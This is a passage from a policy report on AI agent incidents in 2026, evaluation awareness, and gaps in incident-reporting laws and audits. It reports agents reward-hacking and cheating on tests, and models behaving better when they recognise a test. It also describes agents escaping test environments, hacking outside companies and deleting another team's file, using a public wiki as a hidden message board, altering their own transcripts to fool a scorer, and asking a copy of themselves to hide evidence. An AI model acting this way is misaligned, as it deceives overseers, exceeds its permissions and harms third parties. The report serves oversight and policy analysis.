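Models also differ greatly in how often they cheat. In December 2026 the safety company Gray Swan published results from 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that rates of reward hacking ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. AISI found no clear relationship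 between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat, and thinks training methods account for much of the difference. This fits the view that cheating results from training, which developers can change.

### Recognising the test

A low cheating rate is less reassuring if the model knew it was being tested. Some models also reason about the effects of training. In October 2026 the safety laboratory Apollo Research reported that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons, without prompting, about how its conduct in training will affect future models (*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, discusses a training episode in which Claude Mythos 5.2 considered how its answer would affect its own training. Anthropic did not judge the episode misaligned.

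People who favour adversarial assumptions worry that a model able to reason this way could protect bad aims as easily as good ones, and that its test results would then be weak evidence of how it would behave later. Their argument doesn't depend on showing that these models had bad aims.

Models seem to be recognizing tests more often. Anthropic had an investigator examine models' internal activity during automated audits, which place a model in situations where it could misbehave. Awareness of being tested appeared to shape a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Forum contributor cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic did not say whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't correct the audit's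 results for the effect.

The arithmetic shows why the size of the effect matters. If a model recognises a share a of its tests, then

measured rate = a × r₁ + (1 − a) × r₀

where r₁ is how often it misbehaves when it recognises a test and r₀ is how often it does otherwise. Suppose it recognises 40% of tests, misbehaves in 2% of those and misbehaves in 10% of the rest. The measured rate is 6.8%, about a third too low as an estimate of its behaviour when it suspects nothing. If it recognised every test, the measured rate would be 2%, and running more of the same tests would not help.

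Experiments suggest that recognising a test can itself change a model's behaviour. Hobbhahn of Apollo Research describes two in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. A model broke rules covertly more often when researchers removed the passages in which it reasoned that it was in a test, and less often when they inserted such passages into transcripts that lacked them. Ivanov quotes a similar result from an Anthropic system card (the report that accompanies a new model), in which suppressing one internal signal of test awareness moderately increased misbehaviour. Apollo had also tested that model and found nothing egregious, but did not think this was much evidence either way because the model recognised tests so often.

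Merely telling a model about a test can have a large effect on its behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, another forum contributor, peralice (2026), used an environment that tempts models to take a forbidden shortcut. Adding one line that described the environment as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour cut the cheating rate of Anthropic's Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7%. The same line cut the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53%. The size of the effect is very uncertain, because the result comes from a few days' work on one environment, which was chosen because an earlier experiment suggested it would be revealing. But Fable 5.2 also exploited weak grading on an ordinary programming task, after cheating very little in most of the environments designed to catch cheating.

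Test awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes a business simulation in which Fable 5 called price-fixing unethical and then pursued it, often reasoning that nobody real would suffer. Other models misjudge what the testers want. OpenAI gives the example of a model that correctly recognises a safety test but concludes that the test rewards obedience, and so follows a dangerous instruction. According to Forkast, in about 70% of samples from one of Apollo's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol was completely wrong about what the testers were measuring. Evaluators therefore can't correct for test awareness by adjusting every score by the same amount.

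Anthropic acknowledges the uncertainty. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that recognition of tests may be more common than the company believes.

### Accidents of complex organisations

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in 1984, after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, that even flawless management cannot prevent every unexpected failure in a complex technology. He called such failures "normal accidents" and thought that society might need to redesign or abandon some technologies. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) applies his idea to the Hugging Face attack, but argues that society may reasonably accept some accidents, because rebuilding everything would cost more and because accidents teach people how to prevent worse ones.

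Its main comparison is the Morris worm of 1988. Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a self-replicating program to measure the size of the early internet. Because of a bug, the program spread out of control and disabled about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the network. A university commission found that Morris probably hadn't intended chaos but had shown "reckless disregard" for the consequences. It also noted that programmers at the time had no clear security norms.

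The worm led to the creation of a Computer Emergency Response Team, announced five weeks later with four part-time staff. An international network of such teams took more than a decade to build. The essay argues that AI agents need similar institutions soon because, unlike OpenAI, malicious people will not disclose their methods.

It reserves the word "adversaries" for those people and does not discuss whether the word suits software. But its history contains an argument against applying the word to software. In 1988, a newspaper reader pointed out the irony of software vendors blaming Morris for security holes they had shipped. A developer that blames a rogue model for escaping a poorly secured test environment is open to the same criticism.

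Some of the 2026 incidents fit this account well. Anthropic believes its own incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated from the internet as intended. In AISI's tests, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in 9 of 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as it normally did then, and the tests ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic builds into its general releases. AISI no longer enables internet access as standard.

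What happened at OpenAI looks more like negligence than a "normal accident", though. Perrow's normal accidents happen despite good management, whereas OpenAI's responders saw agents misusing the package store on 27 June and let the test continue. Negligence is also a better reason to hold the company responsible, since nobody in particular is to blame for an accident that no management could have prevented.

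Even when a developer is responsible for what its AI system does, it still needs safeguards suited to the danger the system poses. Anthropic seems to accept both points. It blames poor isolation for its incidents, but according to its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" because the incidents had made it less certain.

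### What written reasoning reveals about intent

If a model writes that an action is forbidden and then takes it, the case for calling this deliberate seems strong. AISI saw models write in their reasoning about whether an action would be cheating and then take it. More often, models did not discuss the cheating. Opus 4.7, which sets the length of its own reasoning, rarely wrote any about the specific action that AISI classed as cheating.

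Another study found much more explicit reasoning. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes Thaman's finding that 72% of reward-hacking episodes included a written rationale, which suggested that models often presented the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. The two results come from different tests, so they need not conflict. Together they show that the absence of a stated rationale does not prove that a model was innocent, and that an explicit rationale may describe a mistaken reading of the rules.

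Asking the model afterwards does not resolve this. In AISI's experiments, models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time and often said the rules allowed it. AISI accepts that some of these answers may reflect real misunderstanding, and uses "cheating" without implying an intent to deceive.

Kouremetis's experiment offers a partial test, because a model that had misunderstood the rules should stop cheating once someone explains them. The rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5% under the strictest instructions, which listed the forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Misunderstanding could therefore explain much of the cheating, but so could pursuit of the score, since the warning also made cheating less likely to produce a high one. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, which is hard to explain as confusion about the rules. Four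 cheated more with added instructions than without, though each model had only 23 runs per version, so some of those increases may be due to chance.

### Behaviour outside tests

If models misbehaved only in artificial tests, overseers would have less reason to treat them as adversaries. Anthropic reports that its monitoring of Claude Opus 5 found no sandbagging, malicious actions or evasion of oversight. The undesirable behaviour it did find appeared in fewer than 0.01% of responses and served the user's task rather than a separate goal of the model's.

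This is much lower than the rates in tests, but the units differ. An agent may produce hundreds of completions while working on one task. If such responses were spread evenly, a rate of 0.01% per completion would mean that about 2% of tasks with 200 completions included at least one. Monitors can also miss some of these responses.

The incidents that OpenAI shared with METR from its internal use of GPT-5.6 Sol included attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misconduct. METR still found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported such open misbehaviour, because this suggested that OpenAI would probably notice more serious problems too. It also said it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, since they could have learned to avoid detection.

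The reasoning is sound, but it makes a good result hard to recognise. A fall in detected cheating could mean training worked or that the model became harder to catch. Comparing the same model with and without signs of a test, as peralice did, can help separate these explanations. Checking its work in ordinary use against records it can't alter can also help.

### Planning for capability instead of intent

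Security engineers usually plan for what an opponent could do rather than what it probably wants, because intentions are hard to observe and can change quickly. A bank locks its vault at night even if it has no reason to suspect anyone nearby. For AI, this means giving a model only the access it needs and checking its work independently, even if it has never misbehaved. Rein (2026) argues in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that overseers who treat models as potential adversaries should regard everything the models produce as untrusted.

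The convention also changes how engineers estimate risk. Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance of finding a way out of its test environment. For a single agent that may be acceptable. If 1,000 agents search independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

and if that agent can tell the others, all of them can get out. A faulty valve does not go looking for the weakest point in a plant and share it with other valves. This is the best reason for adversarial assumptions, and it holds whether the agents are pursuing a score, protecting their aims or misreading their instructions.

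An overseer can therefore contain a system without knowing its motive, but the motive affects which remedy will work. Clearer rules help if the model misunderstood, and better grading helps if it was pursuing the score. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass its tests after both changes and still misbehave outside them. The motive also helps predict how a model will behave on other work, because a habit learned from one careless grader may not carry over.

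Overseers who base their defences on what a system can do need to measure its capabilities, and cheating on evaluations makes that harder. METR focused on GPT-5.6 Sol's capabilities because it considers them the more important limit on catastrophic risk from current models, but its estimates of the model's time horizon ranged from 11 hours to more than 270 hours. A cautious overseer would plan for the high end and might build far stronger defences than the model warrants.

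A simple rule shows when a precaution is worth its price:

p × L > c

where p is the probability of the harmful behaviour, L the loss it would cause and c the cost of the precaution, assuming that the precaution works. If isolating a test costs $20,000 and a breach would cost $2 million, isolation is worthwhile whenever p is above 1%. The rate in AISI's tests of Mythos 5 was far higher than that. For a model that summarises public documents and has no network access, both p and L may be so small that even cheap precautions are wasteful. Planning purely for capability leaves p out, so its cost is highest for systems that could do serious harm but very rarely would.

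Treating AI systems as adversaries takes staff time. A monitor that wrongly flags 1% of 10,000 honest runs produces 100 false alarms, which take 50 hours to review at half an hour each. Caution also affects users. Anthropic widened the safety margin on Fable 5.1 because the model had become better at hacking, and says its filters will therefore keep blocking some harmless requests. The same caution in research could stop the tests that reveal what agents do. The Foundation for American Innovation warns that banning whole categories of experiment could slow progress without making anyone safer.

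## Which gaps in incident-reporting law did the 2026 incidents expose?

AI developers know much more than governments about how their models fail, and they may prefer not to disclose those failures. Incident-reporting laws require them to tell a public authority about certain serious events. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue that such reports are especially useful for a technology that changes quickly, because real incidents can settle disagreements about its risks and help governments prepare. The European Commission lists similar aims, including early detection and quick action, for a separate duty to report incidents involving high-risk AI systems.

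By July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted reporting duties for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California followed that September with SB 53. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, a California official said SB 53 did not require a report, and commentators disagree about whether EU law did.

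OpenAI disclosed that attack anyway, but companies were slower to disclose some others. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and then did so by emailing a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when The Wall Street Journal asked for comment. No US federal law clearly requires companies to report such events.

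### What counts as a critical safety incident

California's SB 53 requires developers of "frontier" models, which it defines by training compute, to report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York and Illinois set the usual deadline at 72 hours but define the incidents identically, according to Arnold and Llerena. The statutory text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four categories of critical safety incident.

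| Category | Consequence or condition required | Did the Hugging Face attack qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to a model's weights (its internal parameters) | Death or bodily injury | No |
| A catastrophic risk that materialises | Harm | No, the damage was too small |
| Loss of control of a model | Death or bodily injury | No |
| Deception of the developer | Materially increased catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to elicit the deception | Arguable |

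SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also behave in one of several listed ways, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading its developer's control. OpenAI's agents did both, so their attack fell outside this category only because it did too little damage. It fell outside the loss-of-control category because nobody was hurt.

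That leaves deception, which requires the model to use deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, no public account described whether the agents had tried to hide what they did. The evidence is stronger now because the independent investigators found that some agents had altered their own transcripts, though only in small trials aimed at the automated scorer.

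OpenAI could argue that a scorer only marks a test and is not part of its "controls or monitoring". A regulator could answer that OpenAI uses the scorer to check what a model has done. OpenAI's position that the alterations never reached its monitors' logs may not matter, since the law covers a model that uses deception to subvert monitoring and does not clearly require the deception to succeed.

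The deception must also occur outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking of assigned targets, not deception of OpenAI or an attack on an outside company. Arnold and Llerena therefore think that the incident arguably meets this condition, and the wording supports them. News reports have tended to describe the exclusion too broadly. For example, KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

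The last condition, that the model's conduct must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena consider an attack with limited financial damage and no injuries too remote from mass casualties to qualify. However, hundreds of agents cooperated to break into a company's production systems, which is some evidence that a more damaging attack is possible. Anthropic also raised its estimate of catastrophic risk after that summer's incidents, though mainly because the incidents had increased its uncertainty. SB 53 does not specify how much the risk must increase, or from what baseline.

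Because all three conditions must hold at once, moderate doubts about each can make a duty to report unlikely. If a company's lawyers gave each condition a 60% chance of applying, and the chances were independent, the chance of a duty to report would be 0.6³, or about 22%. Arnold and Llerena make the more basic objection that a company often can't tell whether an incident involved deception or raised the risk to the public until someone has investigated it, and the report is supposed to provide that information.

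California's Office of Emergency Services read the law narrowly. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The office later said that the law was never meant to cover all cybersecurity incidents at AI companies. Snow spoke 16 days before the investigators published their findings about altered records, so his statement is weak evidence of how the law applies to the facts now known. California's attorney general has since announced an investigation into the attack.

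### What the EU counts as a serious incident

The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to track and document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Reports go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. An incident is serious if an AI system's malfunction or other failure directly or indirectly causes death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined.

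This definition is wider than California's, since one injury is enough and there is no billion-dollar threshold. But it is also about harm that has already happened, and the Hugging Face attack does not clearly meet it. The attack injured nobody, and Hugging Face cut the agents off within about two days, so it is hard to argue that the disruption was irreversible, even if Hugging Face's service counts as critical infrastructure.

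The agents downloaded four private code repositories, but it is unclear whether copying confidential code counts as serious harm to property. California's law expressly includes intangible property, while the EU's definition mentions only "property". If the agents obtained personal data, the incident may also have breached fundamental rights, because EU law protects personal data as a fundamental right. In July, KQED reported that it was still unclear whether the agents had taken any data belonging to Hugging Face's customers or partners.

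Two other documents make a reporting duty more plausible. The Commission has issued guidance that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but Fischer and Presta point out that it isn't binding. OpenAI and Anthropic have also signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which commits them to report cyber incidents. The AI Office therefore has a better argument against OpenAI than against a developer that never signed.

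*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta cite the same article but suggest that the definition arguably did not cover the attack. It is even less clear whether OpenAI's smaller incidents were reportable, since there is room for doubt about the most serious one it is known to have had.

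### The dispute over RubyGems

OpenAI notified the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident. A Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that the company had not formally reported its agents' malicious May uploads to RubyGems, but said the AI Office knew about them and was in contact with OpenAI. Earlier in September, the Commission had warned developers to take incident reporting seriously.

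OpenAI maintains that the agents' tasks were harmless and said it could not confirm the outside researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws. It had not reported that the agents used a German wiki as a message board either. Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be interpreting the duty to report fairly narrowly.

The Commission spokesperson's reported remarks establish only that OpenAI had filed no report, but some coverage went further. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, writes that OpenAI failed to submit a report that the Act required. Euractiv suggests the same in its headline but acknowledges in the article that the Act is unclear about how serious an incident must be. OpenAI has a reasonable defence on the wording of the Act alone, because nobody has shown that the uploads caused any of the listed harms. Its defence is weaker under the Commission's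 guidance and the Code of Practice, since many security specialists would call malicious uploads to someone else's service a cyber incident whatever task the agents were doing.

According to Fischer and Presta, the AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face insufficient and opened an investigation. Uuk (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission asked both OpenAI and Anthropic for more information on how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. The two accounts may describe the same inquiry, but a request for information is a milder step than a formal investigation. No account mentions a finding that OpenAI broke the law.

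### Models that are not yet on the market

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, nearly three months after the RubyGems uploads. It can demand information, evaluate models, and ask a provider to restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. The last three powers are of little use when the provider never released the model. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack, for example, were copies of an unreleased OpenAI research model.

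The Commission does not think it needs new powers. In September, when reporters asked about a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow development of the most advanced models, a spokesperson said the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce safeguards. The Commission told Soares that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control, applies from the start of a model's main training run until the model is retired.

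Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, describes the AI Act as product legislation, built around placing things on the market and putting them into service, and says lawyers have not agreed how far the AI Office can use its powers on a model that a developer is still testing. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin adds that a provider can always say it has fixed the problem or replaced the model. Pandit wants regulators to specify which precautions they can demand, such as cutting off internet access until a developer has dealt with a safety problem. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, believes the AI Office has the legal powers but needs more money, expertise and political support.

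The Commission's view is convincing for models that a company plans to sell, because a duty to manage dangers during development would achieve little if it began only at launch. It is less convincing for models built solely for research, which the Act exempts. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released, also took part in the attack on Hugging Face, so the AI Office can more easily claim authority over the case. The Commission's position would be harder to defend in an attack by research models alone.

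Other laws may not fill the gap. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, but Fischer and Presta observe that there is no clear person to hold responsible when agents act by themselves. The EU's product liability rules let a manufacturer argue that a product left its control against the manufacturer's will. Gori asks whether a developer should be able to defend itself by saying it did not want the outcome, or whether regulators should examine what the developer did to prevent it.

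### Lowering the threshold

Arnold and Llerena propose that companies report model theft and loss of control even when nobody is hurt. Their proposal also covers events that are unexpected, show advanced abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, or reveal a safety or security failure. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends that reporting rules cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.

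A lower reporting threshold might have alerted officials before the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July. An OpenAI team noticed the agents' message board and forbidden internet access in late May. If this had been reportable, California's 15-day deadline would have fallen around 10 June, a month before the intrusion. A report prompted by the security alert of 27 June would have been due on 30 June under New York's deadline, but not until 12 July under California's, a day after the intrusion began. Either report would have helped only if an official had understood it and pressed OpenAI to act, since OpenAI's own staff had the same warnings and let the tests continue.

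A reporting threshold can also be too low. Every model that the UK AI Security Institute examined for cheating tried to cheat. If a developer ran 50,000 tests a month and 1% of them counted as near misses, it would have to send the state 500 reports a month, and the important ones would be easy to overlook. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists how to sort incident information among the main choices California faces in carrying out SB 53.

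In August 2026, OpenAI proposed a narrower extension, asking California to amend SB 53 to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Developers would monitor for conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and expose its confidential information. This wording fits the attack on Hugging Face well. It would probably exclude the German wiki, which anyone could edit, and the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own package store, and so leave out most of the early warnings.

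A simpler rule would require a report whenever a model reaches a system outside its test environment without permission. Investigators could usually establish this from network records without deciding what the model intended. The rule would cover the incidents involving the wiki, RubyGems and the package store as well as Hugging Face. Developers and regulators could still disagree about what the developer had permitted, so developers would need to write down the limits of each test beforehand.

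### Internal deployment

Arnold and Llerena want laws to focus more on internal deployment, because developers will often be the first to use their most capable models and may run them with fewer safeguards. SB 53 handles this better than its critics sometimes suggest. Its duty to report incidents covers a developer's frontier models whether or not they have been released, and the reporting form must show whether an incident involved internal use. The Hugging Face attack fell outside the law because of how the law defines an incident. Granting OpenAI's request would still clarify whether a model partway through training is a "frontier model" before it passes the compute threshold.

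SB 53 also requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Arnold and Llerena warn that if companies must report on their risk assessments but the law sets no minimum requirements for them, companies have a reason to do fewer or less thorough ones. Large developers must follow their own published safety frameworks, which have to cover internal use, but each company decides how demanding its framework is.

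### Investigation and sharing

Even a mandatory report might contain little. SB 53 requires the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use. Arnold and Llerena list what officials would still need to know about the Hugging Face incident, including how hard the test environment was to escape, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether it had seen similar behaviour before. Answering the last question would have led investigators to the events of May, which OpenAI excluded from the independent investigation it commissioned.

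GovAI recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. It also wants laws to specify what data developers must keep and to require more reliable ways of tracing an agent to its developer. The 2026 incidents support both of these legal requirements. OpenAI erased the agents' first message board when it replaced the package store, and Hugging Face did not know at first whose agents had attacked it.

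In the EU, the AI Office can already demand information and evaluate models, but it needs enough staff to check what companies tell it. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament point out that the AI Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify providers' claims, such as those about computing power and test results.

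Reports are also useful only if they reach someone who can act on them. SB 53 lets California pass incident reports to the federal government but does not list foreign governments as recipients, so a report filed in California about the Medicare portal might never have reached Australia. Arnold and Llerena note that Article 78(5) of the AI Act allows the EU to share information with other countries under confidentiality agreements. They also criticise some state laws for restricting what officials can do with companies' assessments of internal use. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the EU has backed an initiative by Finland, Norway and 20 other countries for an international body to monitor AI safety. The US government opposes international regulation of this kind.

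### Objections to wider reporting

Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* defends SB 53's narrow scope, arguing that disclosure and incident reporting leave room for experiment and let lawmakers base rules on demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical ones. This is a good argument against strict technical requirements, but it gives little reason to oppose reporting more incidents, because lawmakers need the reports to find out which risks are real.

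How much work reporting creates for companies depends mostly on when they must report and in how much detail. An engineer trying to stop an attack should not have to spend that day writing to a regulator. Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice at first and a full account once the company has dealt with the incident, with periodic reports for less urgent events. A quarterly table of near misses would take far less work than hundreds of separate reports, and officials could ask for details of the ones that looked important.

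Companies also worry about revealing secrets, and publishing a report too early can help attackers. If OpenAI had published the flaw in its package store before the software's developer could fix it, other attackers could have exploited it. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law and requires officials to consider trade secrets and security before passing them on. From 2027, the state will publish only anonymised, aggregated information from the reports.

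This protection also limits what outsiders can learn. Outside experts asked many of the useful questions about the Hugging Face attack, which they could do only because it was public. Because so few companies build frontier models, an anonymised summary may either reveal which company it describes or be too vague for other developers to learn from. Publishing a fuller account after a fixed delay, with the exploitable details removed, would be a better compromise for most incidents.

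A more serious objection is that a duty to report will discourage companies from looking for problems. SB 53's deadline runs from the day a developer discovers an incident, so a developer that never searches its records has nothing to report. Anthropic found its earlier breaches by searching old records after the Hugging Face attack, and it might have been more reluctant to search if each discovery had exposed it to a penalty. GovAI proposes testing "safe harbor" arrangements, which would give some legal protection to companies that report early and candidly. The Commission's reporting template already makes clear that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

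Safe harbours should be limited, or a company could run a reckless test and escape responsibility by reporting the result promptly. A law could waive penalties for late discovery while leaving the company liable for the damage. It would also have to set a minimum standard of monitoring, so that companies did not benefit from failing to look for incidents. Voluntary disclosure creates a similar problem, as Arnold and Llerena observe, because companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that stay silent.

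### Changes by December 2026

OpenAI made its request to California in the last days of the legislative session. On 30 November, Fischer and Presta still described the definition of a critical safety incident as narrow and wrote that no breakout had yet clearly met it.

On 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop safety regulations for AI, as Kuang (2026) reports in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*. LAist's article of the same title (2026) says the order revives parts of SB 1047, a bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack.

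Developers have also made voluntary commitments. In September, OpenAI announced an internal framework for disclosing misaligned behaviour faster. OpenAI and five other companies, including Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord that commits them to four layers of controls and audits.

Other states, including Michigan and Massachusetts, are considering similar laws, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. The federal government, however, has opposed state regulation of frontier AI. In AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey supports mandatory transparency as a starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

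A spokesperson for Newsom told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The law requires California's Department of Technology to recommend changes by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. But the only definitions the department must review are those of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, so it doesn't have to review the definition of a critical safety incident.

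## What makes oversight harder to attack, and at what cost?

A wider duty to report incidents helps most if someone outside the company can check that the reports are complete. Some protections, such as hidden audit questions or identity checks on public comments, defend against one kind of attack. Others defend against several, including auditors with access to a company's records, outside tests of its monitoring, legal protection for employees who report problems, and a search for loopholes before a rule takes effect.

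### How deep an audit goes

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels", which indicate how far readers can rely on an audit. The cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | What the auditor gets | What the audit can still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months of queries to several versions of a system, and some internal documents | Any deliberate concealment, and gaps between documents and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
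| 2, moderate | Months of access, with staff interviews, records of computing use and samples of training logs | Hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud and problems in areas not sampled | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Years of access to all models, relevant staff and decisions | Collusion between several parties, or deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
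| 4, very high | Continuous access, tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January 2026 they thought level 3 might be possible by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027, if large investments began soon.

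At the two lower levels, auditors assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them, which is a serious limitation. Volkswagen's employees, for example, gave regulators false technical explanations for more than 18 months. A level 1 auditor, who takes most of what a company says at face value, would probably have accepted those explanations.

An accurate audit of one product can also give a misleading picture of the company. An audit of ChatGPT, for example, would not have examined the unreleased research model behind most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to look at the whole company, including its unreleased models, computing hardware and how it makes decisions.

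Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle to audits. For a developer with annual revenue of $500 million, the threshold for California's heaviest duties, a $1 million audit would cost 0.2% of revenue. Expert auditors are scarcer than money, and giving them access creates a security risk. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models in March and probed its systems in May. It believes they obtained no sensitive information. Auditors can reduce this risk by working on the developer's premises and equipment, but the developer can then monitor them more easily.

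### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Developers usually negotiate a separate contract with each outside assessor, and can influence when the work happens, what it covers and what becomes public. This allows inspector shopping, where a company picks the inspector it expects to be most lenient. A 2014 Australian review of aviation safety regulation found that the practice was widespread.

No auditor has to be corrupt for this to work. Suppose a system deserves to fail, and each honest auditor has an 80% chance of failing it. A company that hires one auditor has a 20% chance of passing. If it can privately hire up to five and publish only a favourable result, its chance of passing is

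1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

assuming that the auditors' mistakes are independent. New York's hiring-software auditors described a simpler version, in which clients paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose financial ties, work under standard terms and observe a waiting period before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also want a body to supervise auditors, like the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies. Someone other than the developer would have to pay for audits at level 3 and above. Several of the paper's contributors work for groups that assess AI developers, including METR and Apollo Research, so they stand to gain from more auditing.

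A public register where companies had to record each audit before it started would be easy to add, and would at least let readers see that four others had come before the favourable one. If a regulator assigned auditors at random, companies couldn't shop for one at all, but few organisations can assess a frontier developer, and a randomly chosen one might know little about the risk in question.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

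In 2026, Anthropic gave METR unusually deep access to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The case shows what an outside evaluator can contribute and how much the developer still controls. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team, equal to about two and a half full-time people, worked at the company for eleven weeks, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

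Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The removed material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow further acceleration.

Anthropic said the redactions protected "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check, but defended them because the material was commercially sensitive. METR reported this rationale without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

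Anthropic's reason is plausible. Data showing which training changes worked best would directly help competitors, and speeding them up could increase the risks that METR was studying. But the same reason could justify removing almost anything informative, and Anthropic alone decided how to apply it, so it could still hide evidence. The main safeguard was METR's right to say that Anthropic had redacted something and whether its findings depended on it.

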